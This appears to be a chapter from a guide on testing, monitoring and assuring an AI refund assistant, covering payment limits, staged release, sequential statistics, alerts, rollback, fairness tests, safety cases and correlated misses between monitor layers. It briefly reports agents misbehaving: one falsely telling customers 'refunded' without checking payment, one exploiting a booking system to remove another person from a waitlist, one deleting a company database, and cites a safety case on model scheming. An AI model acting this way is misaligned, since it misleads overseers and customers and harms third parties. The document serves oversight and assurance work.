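Before any customer uses the assistant, the retailer can try to break every limit itself. These tests can come much closer to complete than tests of the assistant's replies, because the payment software decides on the basis of a few facts. For a refund without human approval, it checks five conditions:

- the credential is valid;
- the customer may use this order;
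- total refunds on the order stay within $50;
- the assistant has issued fewer than 200 refunds in the past 24 hours;
- the money goes to the card that paid.

Each of the five conditions either holds or fails, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the software should pay in exactly one of them. A script can try all 32 in seconds. It could also try every amount from 1 cent to $1,000, which takes only 100,000 requests. The tester sends the requests directly to the payment software, without involving a language model. The software applies fixed rules, so one attempt per case is usually enough.

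The 32 combinations cover every case only if nothing else affects the decision. If an engineer once added an exception for gift cards, the tests might not reveal it, so somebody also has to read the code. Timing can also cause faults. Two requests that arrive at the same instant may both pass a check that would have stopped one of them if it had arrived later.

### The test list for the refund assistant

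The team builds most of its list from the permission table. The approval tests draw on OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, which advises developers on protecting operations such as bank transfers.

| What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Refund $50 on an order, then 1 cent more | Only the first goes through |
| Send two $50 refunds for one order at the same instant | Only one goes through |
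| Send 201 valid refunds across all servers, just before and after midnight | The last one fails |
| Refund a negative amount, or pay a different card | Refused |
| Open a neighbour's order, or one from 91 days ago | Refused |
| Use a credential after 31 minutes, or in another conversation | Refused |
| Change an address, issue a voucher, or use any other tool of the old staff account | Refused |
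| Request a refund while the payment check is offline | Refused |
| Request $120 with no approval, or with "approved by Anna" in the chat | Refused |
| Use one approval twice | Only one payment |
| Get approval for $120, then change the amount or the card | Refused |
| Use an approval after it has expired | Refused |
| Send the request through an older interface | The same checks apply |

OWASP recommends a final check tied to the payment. If the software checks the approval earlier, an attacker may be able to change the amount between the check and the payment. OWASP also warns that when a new approval method is built on top of old code, an attacker may still be able to use the old method.

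A single wrong result disproves the bounded claim. The engineers then fix the fault and run the whole list again, which costs almost nothing.

Tests of access through the chat itself are less conclusive, because there is no limit to the ways a user can ask for restricted information. IMDA describes a test of an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used 7 accounts and 4 subject areas, which gave only 28 combinations to check. But they also held long conversations in which a user with access only to property data asked increasingly indirect questions about, for example, a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The retailer can establish whether the order lookup refuses a neighbour's order, but it can only sample conversations to see whether the assistant reveals the same information another way.

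### Testing what the model decides

IMDA advises testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and handles errors. Testers should examine whole workflows as well as final answers, test agents individually and together, and repeat each test, sometimes with small changes to the input. For the refund assistant, they might make the order database time out halfway through a conversation, or have the translation agent report that a customer is owed $500 when the original message says $50.

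All of these give only statistical evidence where the result depends on the model. For example, tests can estimate how often the assistant sends a $120 refund for approval, whereas the payment software either blocks an unapproved refund or doesn't. Repeating a test shows how much the agent's behaviour varies, but it can't guarantee what the agent will do.

An agent's behaviour can vary widely between identical runs even when its average scores are stable. The data company Snowflake built a demonstration agent for a fictional lender and tested it on 40 questions. According to Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, average scores moved by at most 0.03 between identical runs, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions. On 8 questions, the first version reached a correct answer by a wrong path. The data were synthetic and Snowflake sells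 the testing software, so the numbers may not carry over to other agents.

An agent can complete its task and still harm someone by the way it does so. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions an agent that was supposed to book a gym class and exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. The article reports on a starter kit for testing agents, which IMDA launched in October 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the kit has four steps: identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

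Realistic tests need a copy of the retailer's systems that behaves like the original. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that supposedly isolated test environments are sometimes connected to live systems, so testers should confirm the isolation before they start.

### Releasing in stages

Even a good copy lacks real customers, so IMDA suggests limiting the first release by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, Singapore's agency for digital government services, did all three with its coding assistant. It began in October 2025 with its own employees, allowed no connections to outside tool servers and excluded critical infrastructure. During that phase, it built central logging for the next one, which extends to other agencies and later to contractors. It also learned that approval requests were tiring people, so it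 let agents run some commands in an isolated area without approval.

Starting with trained users limits the harm, but the results show less about how the system will handle ordinary users, because trained users write clearer requests and seldom attempt fraud. The retailer therefore lets its staff try the assistant for only a few days, then chooses customers at random to use it. The figures in its schedule are invented.

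| Stage | What the assistant may do | Most it can pay in a day | Conversations staff read | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest replies and refunds to staff | $0 | 500 | The suggestions are usually sound |
| 2 | Serve 1% of customers, with 5 refunds a day | $250 | All 1,000 a month | False statements in under 1% of conversations |
| 3 | Serve 10% of customers, with 20 refunds a day | $1,000 | 1,000 at random, plus 100 in Polish | The same with more customers, and under 3% in Polish |
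| 4 | Serve everyone, with 200 refunds a day | $10,000 | 1,000 a month at random | The rate has not risen noticeably |

Stage 1 supports the weakest conclusion. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, a software vendor's guide, points out that testing an agent only as an adviser provides little evidence of whether it can safely act. Staff may correct a bad suggestion without recording it, and customers never see what the assistant would have written next.

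Stage 2 includes only about 20 Polish conversations a month, too few to support the separate claim for Polish speakers. It also provides little evidence about fraud. If 1 conversation in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, staff will see about one attempt, and fraudsters can profit more from a trick once the assistant serves everyone.

The team writes its stopping rules before each stage, while there is no launch date to defend. It stops the same day if the assistant pays outside its limits or reveals another customer's order, because one case is enough to disprove a bounded claim. It pauses large refunds if reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors planted to test them. False statements need a different rule because the retailer has said it tolerates a few.

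### Checking the results every day

Staff read the stage 2 conversations as they arrive, and the team will want to check the count each morning. But ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over ten equally spaced looks, and about 32% over fifty. A team eager to launch can make the opposite mistake and stop on the first day the rate looks low enough.

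A confidence sequence avoids both errors. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of confidence sets that keeps its coverage at all times together, so the result stays valid whenever the team stops. One way to construct such a guarantee is the kind of betting described earlier for subgroup audits. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, use it to monitor question-answering systems that look up documents. After each case, the stake changes as follows:

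new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(M − b)]

Here M is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, b is the tolerated failure rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the team sets before seeing the result.

With b = 0.01 and λ = 2.02, each false statement triples the retailer's stake and each clean conversation reduces it by about 2%. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever rising from 1 to 20, however often the team checks, as in the subgroup audits. If the true rate is 3%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 250 conversations, at which point the team stops the release.

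A second stake, a bet that the rate is below 1%, can show that the assistant is good enough to move to the next stage. Each clean conversation raises this stake by about 0.8%, and each false statement cuts it to a fifth. It reaches 20 after 373 clean conversations. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 300, so being able to check the results at any time takes 73 more. Each false statement adds about 200 conversations to the total. If the true rate is 0.2%, passing takes about 620 conversations on average, or less than three weeks of stage 2. If neither stake reaches 20, the assistant stays in its current stage.

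Some errors take time to discover. Warehouse staff may find out three weeks after a refund that the returned lamp works, so the team waits three weeks before counting the wrong refunds in a stage.

### Watching for a change after release

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring after release as statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts. The aim is to detect a change in a system that used to work well, but the first betting rule does this slowly. After 1,000 conversations with a failure rate of 0.2%, the stake has shrunk to about a hundred-millionth of its original size. If the rate then jumped to 3%, the rule would take about 1,600 conversations to raise the alarm, instead of 250.

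One remedy is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Because the test can then restart any number of times, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 conversations apart on average, which is ten months of reading for the retailer. A rise to 3% triggers the alarm after about 700 conversations, or three weeks.

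Dubey and Huo adjust the size of the bet to past results and never reset the stake. In their simulations, the method raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. The questions came from a benchmark with known answers, and their guarantee does not cover open-ended text. At the retailer's pace, reading 5,000 conversations would take five months. Statistical monitoring therefore suits slow damage, such as a rising rate of wrong advice, and cannot replace limits on payments.

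### What to log

For each tool call, the retailer records the time, the conversation, the exact request, the payment software's decision and reason, any approver, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. It also keeps the replies. The assistant cannot edit or delete these records.

The agent's own trace is not enough to reveal every fault. In another demonstration, Snowflake built three refund agents and planted a fault in two. One requested a refund of the order total instead of the amount the customer had asked for. The other told customers "refunded" after any attempt, without checking whether the payment had succeeded. Both traces showed fast calls and no errors, and only the ledger of actual refunds revealed the faults. The retailer therefore compares every promised refund with the payment ledger each night, and every payment with the customer's request.

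At ten tool calls per conversation, the logs grow by a million calls a month. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. The retailer therefore uses software to search all of its logs, and staff read the alerts and the random sample. Once a week, somebody uses a test account to trigger an alert without telling the person on duty. If nobody responds, the team learns of the fault before a real alert is missed.

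### Alerts that stop the agent

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what each alert leads to, from a scheduled review to halting the agent until a person has assessed the problem. The retailer uses three levels:

- A payment outside the limits, or one with no matching request, switches off all the assistant's payments at once.
- Five refused tool calls in one conversation, or an attempt to open another customer's order, end that conversation and pass it to staff.
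- An unusual rise in refunds for one product goes to a person the next morning.

The second alert stops only one conversation because customers can trigger it deliberately. If it stopped the whole service, anyone could shut down the retailer's support chat by repeatedly asking for a neighbour's order.

An alert can also come too late to prevent harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert and respond. At the retailer, a fraud group could obtain 200 refunds in ten minutes, all within the daily limit, so the team adds a limit of 25 refunds in any hour. If the support manager stops the assistant within two hours, the group gets at most 50 refunds, worth $2,500 instead of $10,000. To choose the hourly limit, the team needs to know how long people take to respond, which it learns from rehearsals.

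### Rehearsing rollback and shutdown

The support manager's switch cancels the assistant's credential in the payment software instead of asking the model to stop. One setting stops payments but lets the assistant keep answering questions, and the other closes the chat. Turning payments off increases staff's refund work from 11 to 28 hours a day, so the retailer needs to know who will do the extra work.

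ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend testing the response to incidents and keeping earlier versions, so that operators can return to one known to behave well. The retailer rehearses both every three months on a copy of the system:

1. Start several conversations, leaving one refund waiting for approval and another approved but unpaid.
2. Trigger an alert without warning the person on duty.
3. Measure the time until the manager uses the switch and until the last payment request fails.
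4. Check that neither refund goes out and that both customers hear about the delay.
5. Restore the previous model, prompt, tools and policy documents together, and run the test list again.

The last step may fail if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, which a rehearsal can reveal. Rollback restores the software but doesn't recover lost money or leaked addresses, so the limits still have to cap the damage done before the rollback.

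### Comparing live decisions between groups

Live refund decisions let the retailer look for gaps between groups that its earlier samples were too small to detect. Suppose that 15% of conversations contain a refund request, and that a third of requests end in refusal. Polish speakers would then make about 300 requests a month. At the same 95% confidence and 80% power as before, the retailer would need about three weeks of requests to detect a refusal rate 10 percentage points higher for Polish speakers. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take two and a half months, and a gap of 2 points would take 15 months. If the team checks every month, it again needs a test that allows for repeated checks, and detecting a gap of any given size takes longer.

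A gap in refusals is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the system is unfair, because the groups may buy different products. A more informative measure, which *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives as an example, is the false negative rate for each group. Here that is the share of customers owed a refund who did not get one. Staff have to review a random sample of refusals to measure it. Counting complaints would take less work but would be misleading, since Polish speakers may complain less if the complaint form is in English.

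For ethnicity or disability, the retailer first has to learn which customers belong to which group. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such data without explicit consent or another specific legal ground, and many customers would object to a shop recording their ethnicity to decide refunds fairly. A voluntary survey is less intrusive. A separate organisation could hold the answers, match them to refund decisions by code number, and return only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals.

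Using a survey makes the sample smaller. If 10% of the 15,000 customers who request refunds each month answer, and 5% of those belong to a certain group, the survey adds 75 people from that group a month. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about ten months. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. For these groups, the retailer relies more on tests that change only the customer's name, which need no personal data.

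Monitoring creates a privacy problem because the logs contain names, addresses and complaints. IMDA wants complete records that nobody can alter, but protecting privacy means deleting personal data once it is no longer needed. The retailer can partly meet both requirements by replacing names with codes in the permanent log and keeping the key separately for a limited time.

### Which changes cancel earlier evidence

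A 15-month comparison relies on the system staying the same throughout, which is unlikely. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* calls for retesting after new data, a new model release or a change in the surrounding software. How much testing the retailer has to repeat depends on what the earlier evidence was about.

| Change | Evidence it cancels | Evidence that survives |
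|---|---|---|
| New model or edited prompt | Error rates, workflow tests, group comparisons | Tests of payment limits and approvals |
| New tool or wider permission | Workflow tests, the worst possible loss | Tests of limits that the new tool cannot bypass |
| New payment software | Tests of limits and approvals | Most error rates for replies |
| New refund policy | Rates of false statements | Tests of limits, if they stay the same |
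| Sales in a new country | Error rates, group comparisons | Tests of limits, if currency and cards work the same way |
| New reviewers or a new approval screen | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Everything that does not rely on reviewers |

IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and require a full one for a new model. The lighter review may be too lenient for prompt changes. When Snowflake gave its lending agent more detailed instructions, the new instructions fixed four known failures but made the agent worse at retrieving information in two categories of question. The average score for correct answers changed by only 0.024, so a team watching the average would have missed the decline. Running all 40 questions cost about $12, cheap enough to repeat after every edit.

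Dubey and Huo measured the effect of relying on old evidence after a change of model. Their system returns a list of possible answers, and the target was for the list to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. After they swapped in a weaker model, the miss rate was 15.4% when they kept the system's threshold from the old model and 8.9% when they set it using fresh data.

Frequent retesting also gives the retailer more chances to pass by luck. To control this, Dubey and Huo divide a single 5% allowance for error among all the attempts, including those the team discards. If the retailer expects ten versions a year, each gets 0.5%, and a clean sample has to contain about 530 conversations instead of 300, which is a manageable increase.

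Evidence can also lose its value when the system has not changed. In an example from SC Media, a tester discovers three months later that the testing software was set up wrongly, and may be unable to tell a client which runs were affected. The retailer therefore stores the versions and settings of both the assistant and the testing software with every result.

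## Writing the assurance case and judging it

After the third release stage, the retailer has sample counts, test results and logs, and somebody must decide whether they justify serving every customer. The assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it.

### Claims, arguments and recorded doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a case as a hierarchy with one top claim, where each step of the argument supports a claim with the subclaims or evidence directly below it. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), developers start with broad claims and keep breaking them into smaller ones that they can test. For example, the retailer could break down the untestable claim "the assistant is safe enough for every customer" into testable claims such as "the assistant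 cannot refund more than $50 on one order".

A good case also records reasons to doubt it, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) explains that a team can build confidence in a claim by listing and eliminating its defeaters. One defeater for the $50 limit is that an older interface might skip the payment check. The team tests that interface and either eliminates the defeater or finds a fault to fix.

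Some doubts will remain. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that for safety-critical systems, somebody should assess, communicate and accept the risk from each one.

### A short case for the refund assistant

The retailer's top claim is that over the next three months, the assistant's errors will stay within limits the retailer has accepted, provided the prompt, tools and refund policy stay the same. The results in the table are invented.

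| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 1 conversation in 100 contains a false statement about the policy | Measured | 3 found in 1,000 random conversations, which puts the rate below 0.8% with 95% confidence | Staff may overlook subtle errors |
| 2. At most 3 in 100 Polish conversations contain one | Measured | None found in 100 | The sample cannot show equal service |
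| 3. Without approval, the assistant cannot refund more than $50 on an order or $10,000 in a day | Bounded | It passed the whole test list, and an engineer from another team read the code | Somebody may add a new way to pay |
| 4. The assistant can open only the logged-in customer's orders | Bounded | It passed the access tests | A thief may log in with a stolen password |
| 5. Reviewers catch at least half of the wrong large refunds | Measured | They caught 28 of 40 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
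| 6. Customers will go on asking much the same things | Assumed | Requests changed little last year | Fraudsters learn |
| 7. The supplier will not change the model without notice | Assumed | The contract requires notice | The supplier may forget |

The argument is that the assistant can do harm by misinforming customers, paying out money wrongly or disclosing orders. Claims 1 and 2 limit misinformation, claims 3 and 5 limit wrong payments, and claim 4 limits the disclosure of orders. The measurements remain valid only if claims 6 and 7 hold. If customers start asking different things, claim 1 loses its support, but claim 3 does not.

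Even if every claim holds, up to 1,000 customers a month could read a false statement, a fault could cost $10,000 a day until somebody stops it, and reviewers could miss four or five incorrect large refunds a month. The finance director accepts the financial risk, and the head of customer service accepts the risk of false statements. Both sign and date the case, which lapses after three months or as soon as a change invalidates part of the evidence.

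Customers bear much of the loss when the assistant makes false statements, and nobody has asked them to accept it. The retailer can take on some of that loss by honouring what the assistant wrongly promised, once a member of staff has checked the conversation.

### Guarding the model or trusting it

The case relies on the payment software for its bounded claims and on the model's measured behaviour for the claims about false statements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these approaches as two ends of a spectrum. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts they understand well. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination.

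Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end because testing alone provides little confidence. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. But if they have examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without failure likely. An engineer can gain that kind of prior confidence in the retailer's payment check by reading it, but nobody can yet examine a language model well enough to do the same.

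Nuclear power stations use this approach. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails. The safety guarantee comes from the shutdown system. The limitation system can be less dependable because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare. For the retailer, the payment limits correspond to the shutdown system, and the filters and instructions reduce how often the assistant reaches those limits.

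Bloomfield and Rushby give several reasons why guards are sometimes not enough. One is that a guard needs accurate information about the world and may need AI to get it. Conventional software can keep a drone inside a permitted area using ordinary navigation equipment, but a self-driving car's guard also has to recognise pedestrians. In the fatal Uber crash of March 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly reliable check on the car's actions would have relied on the same faulty information. The retailer's payment software has a similar weakness when a refund depends on whether a lamp is broken.

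Simple guards can also be crude. Emergency braking prevents some collisions, but it does not deal with every hazard, and frequent false alarms would make a car unpleasant to use. A guard also needs a precise definition of failure, which is often missing for free text. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that both approaches have merit, but they complain that users of the trustworthiness approach often fail to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence they need.

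Later work supports guards but shows that they are incomplete. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends deterministic guardrails and least privilege for agents. It adds that a provable defence needs a precise assumption, such as that attackers cannot tamper with a certain part of the system, and that nobody has established what to assume for agents in general. The retailer assumes that every payment goes through the check, but it has no similar assumption from which to prove that replies are accurate.

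*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in four fields, including power grids and self-driving vehicles. It finds that all four too rarely combine formal verification with monitoring during use, and that human oversight is inadequate. It proposes a shared assurance framework modelled on the graded certification of aircraft and cars, in which the required evidence depends on the possible harm.

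Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an ambitious attempt to build assurance in the AI itself. The company argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both great stealth and an understanding of its situation. The evidence is that the model did badly on tests of these abilities. Barrett and colleagues judged this to be moderate evidence about the tasks tested but only weak evidence about the model in real use.

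They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a change with far-reaching access, even though nobody was hiding anything. Bloomfield co-wrote both this review and the 2024 report, so the review is not independent support for the report. The two accidents are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's view of the theory.

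### What a second layer is worth

Both approaches usually lead to several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists this "defence in depth" among its core safety principles. Darapaneni and colleagues object that everyone recommends layers without calculating how much each one contributes.

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of failures. If they miss independently, they both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If they miss the same cases, they both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, two checks with the same miss rate m both miss

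m² + φ × m(1 − m),

where φ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 10%, this is 1% + 9% × φ, so even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the failures that get through.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on agents' tool calls. Of 1,119 labelled actions, a check should block 560. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. 5.2% got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 written rules missed 13.4% alone. When the rules were combined with one of the same judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

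Adding a simple rule to a model judge can help more than adding a second model judge. In Yang's data, judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same one. AI-written programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research by Nogueira and colleagues on 12 models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

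Making one layer more accurate may not help either. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses. But the judges already caught nearly all of the extra cases the new rules caught, and no combination of three judges and the rules stopped any more cases than before.

To show independence, a team has to run both layers on the same known failures and count how many both miss. If each layer misses 10% on its own, an independent pair would both miss 1%, and an identical pair 10%. A hundred cases would usually be enough to tell those apart, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,000. The cases should include difficult ones from real use, since layers may agree on easy cases and fail together on hard ones. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a field they were not designed for. Yang also did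 not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

Yang found no sign of overlap between the rules and the judges, but even 560 bad actions were not enough to establish independence. Bloomfield and Rushby think testers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent, but cannot validate full independence for very reliable systems. If two independent layers each fail once in 10,000 uses, both will fail together once in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. It is usually more sensible for a team to claim the joint miss rate it has measured than the product of the layers' separate rates.

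Overlap can also distort the retailer's measurements. Suppose its filter and its model judge each miss 10% of false statements, so the filter lets through 100 out of 1,000. If the judge's misses were independent of the filter's, it would find 90 of these. But in Yang's data, when one judge missed a bad action, the other missed it about half the time, so the retailer's judge might find only 50. If the team then corrected for the judge's usual 10% miss rate, it would estimate that 56 false statements got past the filter instead of 100. To avoid this, the team has to measure the judge's error rates on replies that have already passed the filter.

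Passing doubtful cases to people can also make a judge's miss rate look too low. One of Yang's judges asked for human review of 47 of the 560 bad actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The true rate depends on how many of the 47 the reviewers catch, and detection rates as low as those in Anthropic's experiment would put it much nearer 9.8%.

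### What limits and approvals leave open

The short case above has a serious gap because Claim 2 covers false statements to Polish speakers, but no claim covers refund decisions. In the invented name test described earlier, the refund rate was 1.8 percentage points lower under the Polish name. If the name has the same effect on real requests, about five of the 300 Polish speakers who ask for a refund each month are refused one they would have received under an English name.

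The payment limits permit all of these decisions. A refusal reduces the day's total, so the bias moves the assistant further from its cap. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) likewise says that controlling any agent's actions limits how far it can reach but does not prevent abuse within that limit.

Human approval doesn't close the gap, because reviewers see only the large refunds that the assistant proposes, not the customers it wrongly refuses. Of the 450 large refunds a month, only about nine would involve Polish speakers. If four reviewers share the work, each would see about two of these. Each decision may look reasonable by itself, so somebody has to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

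Hiding customers' names from the model would help, but perhaps not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system without access to race may use a proxy, such as a postcode. They suggest applying swap tests to individual decisions. For every refusal, the retailer could change the name, rerun the case, and pass it to staff if the decision changes. On the figures from the name test, staff would receive about 95 extra cases a month. Changing names would still miss any effect of writing in Polish. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the evidence from such methods as weak by itself and would combine it with statistically valid testing.

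The new claim also has to define fairness. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) warn in *AGENTSAFE* that two systems can both be called fair under different measures. Suppose that 100 customers in each of two groups request refunds, and that the policy entitles 60 in the first group and 80 in the second. If the assistant pays 60 entitled customers in each group, the refund rates are equal, which satisfies a measure called demographic parity. But 20 entitled customers in the second group get no refund, so the assistant fails another measure, equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates.

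For refunds, the error rate among entitled customers is the better measure, because the policy determines who should be paid. The name test has already disproved the claim that names make no difference, so the retailer has to correct the assistant and repeat the test before anyone signs the case.

### An assessor's questions

Amer and colleagues want policymakers to put three questions to anyone who proposes a system or a restriction:

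1. What, precisely, is being assured?
2. What might the restriction cost us?
3. Who can question and repair the system?

The first requires the proposer to separate what they have proved, what they have measured and what they merely expect. The retailer's table mostly does this. The case is weak on the second because it includes no claim about honest customers whom the filter blocks or the daily limit delays. On the third, the support manager can stop the assistant, but the case should also cover how a customer can challenge a refusal and who can change the policy. Amer and colleagues add that an approval step alone is not responsible oversight, since a person can approve each action without questioning its purpose.

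An assessor of a particular system needs to go further. Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what DeepMind's case covered. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether the case was about the model alone or also about its tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Their experience suggests some further questions:

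- Which decision does the case support, and did anyone use it to make that decision?
- What exactly is the system, who will use it, and for what?
- How could it cause harm in ways that the case does not mention?
- What observation would make the case invalid?
- Which part do its own writers consider weakest?

An assessor should answer the question about harm on their own before reading the developer's list, because omissions are harder to notice afterwards. They should also ask questions about scope before studying the evidence in detail. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

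Some weak cases are easy to recognise by what they leave out.

| What the case offers | What is missing |
|---|---|
| A list of controls | The claim that the controls support |
| "The model passed our safety tests" | The number of tests, the definition of failure, and the likeness to real use |
| "A person approves every action" | The share of planted errors that people catch |
| "Three layers, each 90% effective" | The failures that all three miss |
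| "We found no bias" | The size of each group and the smallest gap the test could detect |
| "No outstanding risks" | The doubts considered and the people who accepted them |

A list of controls can look thorough and still support no conclusion. If the retailer listed only a filter, a payment limit and human approval, an assessor could confirm that all three exist without learning how much money the assistant might lose.

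### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

The people who write a case usually want to release the system. A developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and read unclear results favourably. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this motivated reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases therefore harm people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

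*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) replies that safety engineers have long known about this problem. They call it "paper safety", meaning a document that only confirms a decision already made. On this view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly made cases. A good case comes from risk management throughout development, so its writers find hazards while they can still change the design. This reply is only partly convincing, because a developer under pressure can produce the paperwork for risk management too. Greenblatt's alternative has the same weakness, since developers also choose which evidence to collect.

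Asking somebody to argue the opposite is more promising. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system in DeepMind's case was not safe, and wrote three "counter-cases", or structured arguments against the main one. A counter-case for the refund assistant might claim that it underpays Polish speakers, and point out that reviewers never see refusals, the complaint form is in English and the Polish sample covers only false statements. A colleague could have written this in an afternoon and exposed the gap before release.

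A full review takes more work. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case, about four person-months in total, and this was enough for only one round of comments. For the refund assistant, that much work would cancel out more than five weeks of the staff time the assistant saves. The effort is easy to justify for a model that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the retailer would do better with a few days' work by someone who gains nothing from the launch.

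### Who does the judging now

Large companies check some of their own controls. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes teams at Google that attack the company's systems, look for vulnerabilities and verify that security controls work as intended. Such teams know the systems well but work for the company whose products they judge. Outside reviewers are more independent, but they often have less access. *Mind the Gap* reports that standards and accreditation for third-party AI auditors are still developing.

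In the United States, six AI companies have agreed to outside checks under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that develop the most advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists these as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

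Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

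The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who judges it, and two auditors may apply different standards. The auditors assess whether the controls work as intended, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests without anyone having decided whether 90% is enough. The audits will be much more informative if the companies also publish the claims their controls are meant to support.

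Even a thorough audit of the retailer's model supplier would support only part of the retailer's case. It might justify more confidence that the supplier will announce model changes, but it would not cover the retailer's payment software, reviewers or treatment of Polish speakers. The retailer still needs its own assessor for those.
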